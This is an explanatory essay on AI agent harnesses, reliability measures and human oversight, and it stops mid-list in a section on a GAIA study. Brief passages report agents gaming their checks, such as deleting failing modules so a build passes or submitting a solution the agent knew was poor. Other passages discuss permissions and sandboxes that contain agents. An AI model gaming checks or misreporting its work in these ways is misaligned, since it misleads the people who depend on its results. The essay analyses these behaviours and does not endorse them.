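# Do reliable AI agents need more than a language model, and do people need to oversee their development?

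## What is an AI agent made of, and what is in dispute?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result, and repeats this until it stops. A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Ordinary software, which engineers call the harness or sometimes the scaffold, passes text to the model, carries out the actions it chooses and keeps a record. Companies use agents to write and repair programs, search the web and handle customer requests.

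People who build and study agents disagree about how much of this arrangement will last. Some argue that the harness mostly patches the weaknesses of current models, that dependable agents will need separate components for planning and memory, and that people will have to stay involved because much of what experts know is unwritten. Others argue that better models will take over each of these jobs in turn. Much of the argument concerns reliability and is hard to follow without knowing how an agent works.

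### The loop, on one small task

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test, a short program that checks whether another program gives the right answer. This one feeds 29 February to a date function and gets an error back. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs for any such request. For the date bug it would go roughly like this:

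1. The harness assembles a prompt: general instructions, a list of tools, rules about files and permissions, the current folder, and the programmer's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces text, which is either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests the command that runs the tests.
3. The harness runs the command and appends the output, error message included, to the prompt.
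4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which asks to open the file with the date function. On the next rounds it asks to change a line and then to run the tests again.
5. The tests pass. The model writes a message to the programmer instead of requesting a tool, and the loop ends.

The loop ends because the model has stopped asking for tools, which doesn't guarantee that the repair is good. Deleting the test would also have removed the error. According to Willison's *How coding agents work*, a basic loop takes a few dozen lines of code, but a good one takes much more work.

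Willison explains that the model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the whole session every time. The session and the model's reply must therefore both fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls for a single request and run out of room. When a session passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. Early versions of Codex used a summary that the model wrote in plain text. Codex now calls an OpenAI service that returns a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, which is meant to preserve more of what the model had understood.

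Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds, and they stay fixed while the agent works. If the agent discovers on Monday that a project's tests run only from a certain folder, that information exists as text in the session. The agent starts Tuesday without it unless the harness saves the text and includes it in a later prompt.

### Capability and reliability

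An agent that fixes the date bug once may fail to fix it a second time, because the model's output is partly random. Capability is whether an agent can succeed at a task at all, while reliability is how consistently it succeeds when someone repeats or varies the task.

Two similar-looking measures capture the difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits work where a good test can identify a successful attempt. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for jobs like customer service, where every attempt reaches a real customer. If an agent succeeds in 15 of 20 runs of one task, then of the 190 possible pairs of runs, 105 contain two successes and 10 contain none, so pass^2 is about 55% and pass@2 is about 95%.

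The gap widens as the number of attempts, k, grows. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave each model they tested 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, and had a program check the resulting database records. One open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks and every time on 11%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks.

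That last figure is much higher than it would be if attempts were independent and every task equally hard. In that case, pass^k would be the single-attempt success rate raised to the power k, the formula given in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which yields about 0.03% for Claude Opus 5. The real result is so much better because the model is nearly always right on some tasks and often wrong on others. This difference matters a good deal to someone deciding which tasks to hand over, but a single average doesn't show it.

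METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a different measure. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve of each agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80% success. Both measure the difficulty of a task rather than how long the agent works, which is usually much less. METR saw clustering here too. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

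METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons, and that both doubled about every 205 days. In a METR update of November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that public models are still quickly improving at the skills needed for AI research, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The measure is therefore weakest at the levels of reliability that unattended work may require.

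*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability more broadly, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Its definition covers whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with faults and reworded instructions, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the study found that large gains in capability over 24 months brought only small gains in reliability. This is weak evidence against the idea that better models automatically make agents reliable, because one benchmark had only 26 usable tasks, and the study used one harness per benchmark, so it did not test whether a different harness would have helped.

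### How errors compound, and what repair does

An agent that rarely makes mistakes on a single step can still often fail a long task. Suppose a larger bug takes 100 steps to fix, every step has to be right, and each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. The agent's chance of fixing the bug is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%.

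A better model can raise the success rate from 37% to 90%. So can keeping the original model and adding something that catches and repairs nine in ten errors before they do damage. This leaves an unrepaired error in one step in a thousand, the same rate as with the better model, so the task again succeeds about 90% of the time. In general, if e is the error rate per step and r is the share of errors repaired, the chance of getting through n steps is (1 − e(1 − r))^n. Repairing only half the errors gives a success rate of 61%.

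The formula assumes that repairs do no harm. If the checker also spoils one correct step in a hundred by trying to fix it, the error rate per step rises back to about 1.1% and the agent completes the task only a third of the time.

This arithmetic is the same wherever the repair comes from. In the date example, the model might read the error message and correct its own edit. The harness might run every test after each change and send the failures back. Or the programmer might read the change and reject it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that experimenters record the model, the prompts, the memory, the verifier that checks results, the recovery policy and the point where a person steps in, because otherwise nobody can tell which one caused an improvement. It also counts failed attempts, recovery and review towards the cost of each success.

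Some evidence suggests that agents now fall short at recovering from problems. Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by their most visible fault. In 80% of them, averaged over models, that fault was a failure to recover from a tool error, a failed lookup or an unmet precondition. For Claude Opus 5 the share was 96%. The most visible fault may not be the underlying cause, however. Models have also improved at recovering. METR's 2025 paper noted that newer models adapted to mistakes, while an older version of GPT-4 tended to repeat the failing action.

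The independence of steps is an assumption, and recovery breaks it. An agent that notices at step 40 that its edit at step 12 was wrong can go back, so the error at step 12 was not final, and success falls off more slowly with length than the formula predicts. Researchers have tried to read the amount of recovery off METR's curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% one. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People did better than a constant rate allows. They succeeded about half the time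 at an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at twelve hours, where a constant rate would leave under 1%. (Ord's text gives 6.25% for twelve hours, which is the value for six.)

Ord has since changed position, and concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls as an agent gets further into a task. This would improve an agent's chances of finishing long tasks.

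The curves cannot settle this, as Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If agents fail 0.1% of steps in half of all tasks and 5% in the other half, and neither rate changes, ten-step tasks succeed 79% of the time on average. Compounding that figure predicts 10% success for hundred-step tasks, but the true average is 46%, because agents still complete most of the easier tasks. Someone looking only at the averages would wrongly conclude that agents become less likely to fail at each step as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the usual fitted curve, unless it falls steeply with task length, is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays level or rises within each task.

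Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the opening steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. The tasks were artificial, but the result suggests that a 99% per-step success rate measured on short tasks may be too optimistic for long ones, even before errors compound across steps.

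### Three claims that can come apart

The case for building more around the model combines three claims. One is that current agent designs are temporary workarounds. Compaction, for instance, exists because context windows are limited. The two camps disagree about what should replace these designs, but both can accept much of this claim, because a harness that makes up for one model's weaknesses may be useless to its successor.

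Another claim is that reliable agents need other components, such as a planner that works out a sequence of actions in advance or a store of past events. A component can be useful without being necessary. One that raises the success rate from 37% to 90% is worth having today, but a model with a tenth of the error rate would do as well without it. To show that agents need the component, someone would have to find a benefit that persists as models improve, or a guarantee that training cannot provide.

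The third claim is that people must stay involved because expert work depends on tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. Whether this is true does not depend on whether agents need parts other than a language model. People might also have to stay involved for other reasons, such as legal responsibility.

"Beyond the language model" is also ambiguous. It can mean more software around the same model. AISafety.info defines scaffolding this way, as code around a language model that usually doesn't change the model's internals. Codex already has a planner in this weak sense. The model does the planning, using a tool to write and update a list of steps that the harness stores.

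The phrase can also mean separately trained components with their own weights, such as a second network that evaluates results or predicts what an action will do. Such a network may catch mistakes that the language model misses. The phrase can also refer to a different kind of model, perhaps one that keeps learning while it works. Evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others. For example, an experiment showing that a to-do list helps an agent has no bearing on whether the field needs a new kind of network.

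Further training of the same network falls outside all three. *Components of A Coding Agent* defines a reasoning model as a language model optimised to write out intermediate steps and to verify itself more. The model therefore does some checking that another designer might have given to a separate verifier. Academic papers also differ on what counts as part of the model. *From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 108 papers, treats planning and memory as mechanisms of language models, while some earlier surveys it discusses treat them as modules of an agent.

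### One practitioner's case for added components

The 2025 post *Sleeping Machines* argues for adding components to agents, based on its author's experience as an AI systems architect who had deployed about 20 of them over 18 months. One agent was assigned to make a messy codebase build without errors. An hour later the build succeeded because the agent had deleted the failing modules. Another agent tried four wrong fixes and then returned to the first as if it were new. The author blames the design: "The weights are fixed. The session context drains away."

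The post proposes seven remedies: measures of success that the agent cannot game, a memory that sorts and condenses what it stores, limits on time and computation, an explicit model of states and transitions, a list of goals that the agent maintains, a way for outcomes to change later behaviour, and numerical estimates of uncertainty. Some of these are components in the sense at issue. The first is a better specification of the task, and it bears most directly on the deleted modules, since a planner whose goal is a successful build might also have planned to delete them.

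The author also made four dated predictions and, when a reader asked, attached probabilities.

| By | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | A top-three open-source agent framework includes, by default, a memory of past events with nightly consolidation | about 40% |
| December 2026 | At least two major commercial model services offer calibrated uncertainty scores for words or passages | about 35% |
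| January 2027 | Limits on time and computation are standard in more than half of the production systems discussed at major engineering conferences | about 80% |
| June 2027 | A widely used coding agent gains a world model that raises multi-step success on complex projects by more than 20% over context alone | about 50% |

The post makes dated predictions, which most writers on this subject don't, but they would do little to settle whether its view is right. Three of the four concern what developers adopt, and developers may adopt a memory store because it is useful for now. The 80% prediction is safe, since the author says such limits are already everywhere in production under other names. Only the prediction about world models includes a comparison with an agent that lacks the component. The author would accept being wrong if none of the four were mainstream by January 2028. If the predictions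 are independent, the stated probabilities imply about a 4% chance that all four fail, so this test is unlikely to refute the view. The post's evidence also comes from only one person's deployments and includes no trials of the same agent with and without each remedy.

### Oversight while building and while in use

While building an agent, people choose training tasks, write the tests that define success, judge sample outputs and decide which tools it may use. Once it is in use, people may approve particular actions or review finished work, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. In Codex, for example, the harness gives the model instructions on when to ask the user's permission before running a command.

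An expert's unwritten judgement could enter during training or while the agent runs. If an experienced programmer can pass it on by grading thousands of attempts during training, the agent may need less supervision later. If nobody can pass it on that way, someone has to apply it case by case. So even if people must take part in development, it doesn't follow that they must watch every run, and an agent that runs unattended may still rely heavily on what it learned from the people who trained it.

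How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on whether someone reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants spread widely despite their faults because programmers review the output. They argue that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough for an assistant but unacceptable for an agent that works unsupervised.

Time horizons provide little evidence about how well agents handle work that requires tacit knowledge. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so that agents and the people it times start with the same information. It compares those people to new hires or freelancers. METR notes that real work draws on earlier conversations, familiarity with the project and tacit knowledge, all of which the tasks leave out.

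## Are today's agent designs workarounds for weak models?

Engineers often add a component to a harness because the model keeps failing at something. If the next model no longer fails at it, the component wastes time and money. In an account of building a harness for long programming jobs, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes that every component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". Some of these assumptions are wrong from the start, and others stop being true when a better model comes out. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advises developers to keep asking what they can stop doing, and warns that an outdated component can hold a better model back.

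If every component is a workaround for weak models, harnesses should shrink towards nothing as models improve. There is good evidence that some components have become unnecessary, but much weaker evidence that all of them will.

### The bitter lesson and the thin harness

The idea is older than language-model agents. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) described a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps in the short term. Progress then levels off, and eventually a general method that uses far more computation, through search or learning, overtakes the hand-built one. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Sutton describes similar histories in Go, about 20 years later, and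 in speech recognition and computer vision. He attributes the pattern to researchers designing as if the available computation were fixed, when its cost falls exponentially. An engineer who designs a harness as if the model were fixed makes a similar mistake.

Sutton objects to building "how we think we think" into AI systems, which is a narrower claim than some people who cite him suggest. His objection applies to a harness that forces a model to follow a programmer's idea of good planning, but not to a store for passwords. He also praises search as much as learning, and learning played only a small part in the 1997 chess program. So the essay doesn't imply that one neural network should do everything.

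Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, applied the lesson to agents in a 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Before reasoning models existed, developers built systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. Reasoning models could then reason when given only the question, and Brown said the extra machinery in many ways made results worse. He expects models to also replace today's scaffolds and the routers that decide which model should handle a request.

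People who quote Brown tend to leave out his qualifications. He said a scaffold is worth building if it helps a product now, but not if it takes six months of work. He had no objection to giving a model separate software that checks whether a chess move is legal. He also pointed out that a robot can't undo breaking something, so it makes sense to try an action first in a simulator, which is also software outside the model.

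Boris Cherny, lead engineer of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described the practice that follows from this view in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, also from 2025. He called the product "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model" and said his team rewrote it every three or four weeks, making it simpler each time. The team considered elaborate memory designs but chose a text file that the harness loads automatically. Cherny said compaction stayed in the harness because the model could not yet rewrite its own memory.

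Lee (2026) makes the broadest version of this argument in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, and expects the next generation of models to make almost all harness code unnecessary. One of Lee's examples is a research agent built by the engineer Lance Martin. In 2024 models could not call tools reliably, so Martin's program split each report into sections and had parallel workers write them. When tool calling improved, he rebuilt the agent but kept the parallel writing. This leftover structure harmed the reports because the sections did not fit together. The reports improved once he moved all the writing into a single final step.

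Lee suggests asking how long each piece of a harness would take to remove, because a piece that takes a week rather than an hour makes it harder for the developer to change course. Yet Lee also wants agents that act on real systems to have a short list of permitted tools, narrow credentials, approval for actions that change data, an audit log and a kill switch, which together are a fair amount of software to keep.

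### Anthropic's application builder

The best-documented case of a newer model making a component unnecessary comes from Anthropic's account of trying to get Claude to build whole applications from a short request without help. An earlier harness ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too soon as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, because the same session continued with a shortened history. The harness therefore used context resets, which cleared the window entirely and started a fresh agent with a written handover. Resets solved the problem but made runs slower, more expensive and more complicated. Opus 4.5 largely did not behave this way, so the author dropped the resets and went back to compaction.

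The new harness had three agents, each a model with its own instructions:

- The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Its instructions told it to be ambitious and to avoid detailed technical decisions, since an early mistake would spread to everything built on it.
- The generator wrote the code in sprints, one feature at a time.
- The evaluator opened the running application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and graded it. If any grade fell below a threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

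Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. One of these agreements had 27 criteria. The evaluator was too lenient at first, and the author spent several rounds adjusting its instructions.

This harness and a single agent, both running Opus 4.5, each built a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its game did not respond to the controls. The harness's program was more polished and its game was playable, although a wall too high to jump blocked one level. The harness cost more than 20 times as much to run as the single agent.

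The author then tried to simplify the harness, first by cutting it back radically while also adding some new ideas. This version failed to match the original, and because so much had changed at once, the author couldn't tell which parts had mattered. So the author started again, removing one component at a time and checking the result.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work. The sprints were removed, and the new model wrote code coherently for over two hours without them. The planner was kept because without it the generator started building before it had written a specification and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator was also kept, but it graded the work at the end instead of after each sprint. It wasted money on tasks that Opus 4.6 could handle reliably alone, but still found real faults on tasks at the edge of the model's ability. For example, in a music program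 that took about four hours and $124 to build, it reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button did not record anything.

This evidence is useful but has some obvious weaknesses. One person judged a handful of applications, mostly by using them. The author removed the sprints just as a better model arrived and reports no run of Opus 4.5 with only the sprints missing, so the sprints may never have been necessary. Removing parts one at a time can also mislead when two parts compensate for each other, because removing either one changes little while removing both does damage. The planner's benefit is also hard to interpret because the planner was told to be ambitious, and a generator with the same instructions might have built just as many features.

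More recent evidence supports this. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations for models such as Opus 5. One deleted rule was to write almost no comments in code. Older models wrote so many bad comments that the rule was worth having, even though it was wrong for some users. The new instruction is to match the surrounding code.

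The 80% figure somewhat overstates how much disappeared, because Anthropic moved the instructions for checking and reviewing code into separate files that the model opens when it needs them, and moved others into the tool descriptions. Some of the old rules also guarded against rare disasters such as deleting files. A small increase in such disasters could easily go unnoticed in an average score on coding tasks.

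### Does it follow that every component will expire?

Resets, sprints and the rule about comments all compensated for weak judgement or poor coherence over long sessions, and later models improved in both judgement and coherence. Their removal is a good reason to expect that developers will remove similar components, but it is weak evidence about components that exist for other reasons. Published accounts also overrepresent removals, because developers usually have little to write about when they keep a component, such as a permission check, unchanged for years.

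Whether a component is still useful also depends on the task. In the earlier 100-step example, a checker that repairs half the errors raises the chance of success from 37% to 61%. With a model that makes a tenth as many errors, the same checker raises it from 90% to 95%, which may be too small a gain to justify using it. But if users give the better model 1,000-step tasks, the checker again raises success from 37% to 61%. Real errors are less regular than this, but the evaluator in Anthropic's harness similarly stopped being useful on the old tasks and remained useful on harder ones. The write-up of that harness concludes that the range of worthwhile designs "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves.

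Some components become more useful as models improve. *Agent Harness Design* reports how three models with the same compaction setup scored on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much room for compaction it had, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic attributes the gains to the newer models choosing better what to remember. Those models are also better in general, so compaction does not explain the whole difference.

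Compaction also shows that a model can take over part of a component's job without making the component unnecessary. In 2025 Cherny described compaction as something the model could not do. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later announcement of a coding model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows through compaction". Training improved the model's ability to decide what matters, but software outside the model still has to detect that the window is filling up and replace the old text with the new. Training a model inside a harness also makes it hard to tell which of the two caused an improvement. Lee argues that a model trained with one set of tools and instructions is at a disadvantage in a harness that uses different ones.

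Sorting components by what they do gives a clearer answer than counting how many have gone.

| What the component does | Examples | What a better model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Makes up for poor reasoning | Context resets, sprints, rules about comments, fixed sequences of model calls | It can make the component unnecessary |
| Supplies information the model cannot deduce | A team's conventions, private documents, the result of an experiment | It finds and uses the information better, but still needs a source |
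| Connects the model to tools, durable records and permissions | A place to run code, a session log, stored credentials, approval rules | It may need a different design, but the job remains |

The argument about expiring assumptions applies fully to components that make up for poor reasoning, but some components also do other jobs. The planner in Anthropic's harness did some reasoning that the generator had skipped, and it also supplied a preference for ambitious products that nobody could have deduced from a one-line request. A better model might do that reasoning itself, but someone would still have to state the preference.

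### Information that the model cannot deduce

Jerry Liu's changing views show how the argument applies to supplying models with information. Liu runs LlamaIndex, which began as a popular open-source framework for connecting language models to data. In March 2026, Latent Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* quoted him as saying that "The Model Harness is Everything" and that the biggest barrier to getting value from AI is people's ability to design the context and workflow around a model. Later that year, on the podcast Chain of Thought, he said that general-purpose harnesses such as Claude Code had made many of the old framework patterns less relevant. He now advises against overengineering a solution to a hard task, because waiting six months for a better general agent may be enough.

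Liu still saw a need for context, however. An agent preparing someone for a customer call needs the transcripts of earlier calls and the recent emails, because even a very intelligent model can't work out what the customer said last month. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it shortened Claude Code's prompt. It tells users to leave out anything the model could work out from their files and to use the space for "gotchas", such as an unusual rule about where a project keeps certain definitions.

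This argument supports the agent's need for information more than any particular way of delivering it. Many AI applications find relevant text by converting documents into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and looking for entries with similar numbers. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven agent harnesses, nearly all of them for coding, and found that none searched code this way. The harnesses used ordinary text search and file listings instead. Lee sees the old retrieval systems as a response to small context windows. Barbaste and colleagues give reasons more specific to code. It changes so often that an index quickly goes out of date, and exact names and file paths make ordinary search very effective. Under either explanation, the agent still has to look up information.

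Some information does not exist until the agent acts. Komesarook (2026), in *To Scaffold or Not to Scaffold*, gives the examples of negotiating a deal and running an A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Even a model with unlimited context and perfect reasoning would have to make the offer or run the test, then wait for the response or result.

 

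Komesarook's point is correct, but it justifies only a small harness. The agent needs a way to act, a way to wait and a record of what it was doing, and a simple loop with a few tools can provide all of these. Komesarook also expects most scaffolding to disappear.

### Tools, records and permissions

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that the useful question is what a model can do together with other software. In his *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, a model writes a one-line program to count the letter r in a string. A better model could count the letters itself, but Brooker estimates that this would cost about a million times as much per example. His more serious example is an Amazon service that checks the answers of models and agents. A language model extracts rules from a set of documents and extracts facts from the answer. A solver, which is a program that reasons exactly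 about logical statements, then checks whether the facts are consistent with the rules and can justify its conclusion.

Brooker thinks this is compatible with the bitter lesson, because a solver does not encode how people believe they think, though he concedes in a footnote that some of the rules of thumb inside solvers might do so. His cost argument should hold as long as running a large network costs more than running a short program. It supports giving models good tools, but does not settle whether the model or the harness should decide when to use them.

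Anthropic has moved that decision from the harness towards the model. Letting Opus 4.6 write code to filter its tools' output, instead of reading all of it, raised its BrowseComp score from 45.3% to 61.6%. The harness still has to provide a safe place to run that code.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* builds on this distinction between decisions and connections. The company expects the loop around the model to keep changing, so its hosted service separates that loop from the session log and from the sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent runs code. Each part has a simple interface that is meant to stay the same when engineers replace the code behind it. The design also keeps passwords and access tokens out of the sandbox. Giving the agent a token with limited powers would be easier, but that assumes the model cannot do much harm with it. The assumption gets less safe as models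 get more capable, which is a reason to strengthen the harness.

This helps explain how people can disagree so sharply about whether harnesses are thin or thick. Barbaste and colleagues include mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines. Codex has about a million lines, but the two agents' reported scores on a standard set of programming problems are in the same range. Those scores come from different models and test conditions, so they cannot show that the extra code does nothing for performance. Comparisons that change the harness but keep the model the same are better evidence of whether it does. The source code shows that much of the extra code is for safety, recovery from faults, the user interface and extensions.

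Claude Code is similar. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites a study that classed about 1.6% of the product's code as AI decision logic and the other 98.4% as operational harness, including safety controls and context management. Cherny called it the "thinnest possible wrapper" in 2025, and it has grown since. That description is still fair if it means that little code tells the model how to think, but it understates how much software a company needs to run an agent for its customers.

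### Who gains from each view

Latent Space notes that companies tend to praise what they sell, whether models or harnesses. Brown and Cherny work for model developers. Liu's company sells software that extracts text from documents, and he expects that kind of context to remain valuable. Brooker's employer sells the checking service he describes. Anthropic has interests on both sides, since it sells models, a coding agent and a hosted service for running agents.

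None of this makes their arguments wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to what they concede. Liu conceded that much of the framework approach his company had popularised was losing relevance, although saying so also suits the company's new business. Anthropic would benefit if customers believed that a new model solved everything, but it reported that its planner and evaluator still helped.

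### A harness for human attention

In a 2026 essay, McAteer considers what would remain of the harness if models kept taking over parts of it. Developers train a model inside a harness, the model learns some of the harness's jobs, and the developers delete the code that did them. McAteer expects this to continue with tool selection, memory and the coordination of several agents. Permissions, identity, trust and legibility would remain in the harness, because a model that sets its own permissions is effectively unrestricted. The harness would then mainly control when the agent may interrupt people and which decisions need their approval.

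Komesarook reaches a similar view by considering costs. The price of running a model at a given level of ability falls quickly, while an hour of a person's time does not get cheaper. Software that uses more computation to save human attention therefore becomes better value each year.

Better models may make even some of this part of the harness unnecessary. Judging whether a question is worth an interruption is a skill, and McAteer expects agents to learn it from people's corrections. The authority to approve a payment or a deletion, however, comes from the person or organisation responsible for the result. McAteer predicts that by August 2027 every company building agents will offer settings for when an agent may interrupt its user. Widespread adoption would show that customers want these settings, but not that they will still need them several model generations later.

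## How much does the software around the model matter when it is measured?

Much of the evidence on whether harnesses are still needed comes from the people who build them. A more direct test is to keep the model the same, change the harness and compare the scores. Researchers have done this many times, and the differences range from undetectable to 28 percentage points. Noise and unequal conditions explain part of that range. The rest depends on what the harness adds and what the model could already do.

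### Commercial harnesses against general ones

In February 2026 METR checked whether its time horizons were too low because it used general-purpose harnesses instead of the ones that AI companies sell. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, which is little more than the basic agent loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which has more structure. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once for strategic advice, several times to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals. It then carries out the highest-rated proposal.

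The difference was not statistically significant for either model. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Researchers make each bootstrap sample by drawing at random from the real results, allowing repeats, and then recalculate both time horizons. Repeating this many times shows how easily the ranking could change with a different set of results. A figure near 50% means the data favour neither harness, and a difference usually counts as significant only if the figure is below 2.5% or above 97.5%. The GPT-5 result therefore leans towards Triframe but does not establish that it is better. Neither percentage measures the size of the difference, and 50.7% could come from two equally good harnesses or from data too noisy to separate them.

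METR also checked whether the commercial harnesses had needed a larger budget of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Opus 4.5 could use 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 could use 16 million. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off within 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million and found that the time horizon barely changed.

METR's measurements have other limits. OpenAI also had a version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex. It might do better there, but METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. METR adapted the two products only roughly, and extra instructions against giving up early might have helped moderately. People mostly use both products while checking in on the work, but these tasks had no user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted. In one run, Opus 4.5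 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor only at the last step of its plan, and submitted it anyway.

This is good evidence that the work companies put into their harnesses adds little on METR's unattended tasks. It doesn't show that structure is useless, because Codex is a fairly simple loop, and the most elaborate of the four harnesses did better than Codex, though not significantly.

### Similar accuracy, different cost

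*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) compared companies' own harnesses with mini-SWE-agent, a very small harness that gives the model only a command line. The 284 tasks involved answering questions about a codebase, writing tests and reorganising code without changing what it does. Each agent had three attempts at each task.

| Model | Average success, company's harness | Average success, mini-SWE-agent | All three attempts, company's harness | All three attempts, mini-SWE-agent |
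|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 38.0% | 29.2% | 28.9% |
| Opus 4.7 | 41.9% | 38.9% | 29.2% | 27.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 31.8% | 22.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.2% | 23.7% | 13.9% | 11.3% |

Each average has a margin of error of about three points, so most of these gaps could individually be due to chance. But all four are in the same direction, which suggests a small real benefit. Upgrading from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 made a bigger difference, about seven points in either harness. The averages also hide differences between kinds of work. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 was ten points better at reorganising code and almost five points worse at writing tests.

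A larger comparison found even less effect on accuracy. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The best and worst harness differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Across all the runs, the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, while the choice of task explained 32%. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% of the tasks, so a better harness could have raised their scores only slightly. Inkling, the weakest of the three, had more room to improve. It scored lowest in Pi, a harness with more tools than mini-SWE-agent, so extra tools did not reliably help it.

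Harnesses affect cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the Pi harness and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that a harness with only a command line was about as accurate as Claude Code and Codex on 100 tasks, but costs differed significantly. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), running Claude Opus 5 on 120 tasks cost $70 in Pi, $114 in Claude Code and $162 in the most expensive harness.

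Many reported gains in accuracy are too small to trust. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a comparison on 45 tasks detects a 12-point difference only about half the time, and one on 445 tasks detects a difference of about five points 80% of the time. It recommends running the same harness twice to see how much the score changes by chance. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five harnesses, all using the older model GPT-4o, on 300 programming problems. The best harness solved 147, and the five together solved 184. *ReCreate* attributes the 37 extra problems to differences between harnesses, but five runs of the best harness would together also have solved more than 147 different problems, because results vary by chance.

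Some gains are too large to dismiss this way. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the original SWE-Bench Pro from 43.6% in a standard research harness to 52.7% in its own. Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of that benchmark's 731 tasks, so the exact figures are doubtful. Still, Sonnet 4.5 was failing about half the tasks, so a better harness could raise its score much more than in the later comparison.

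### The GAIA study

The 28-point gap comes from Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a set of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason in several steps, and Level 2 is harder than Level 1. The study was preregistered, meaning that Starace published the predictions and the planned analysis before collecting data. It tested five models in three harnesses:

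- ReAct, the simple loop.
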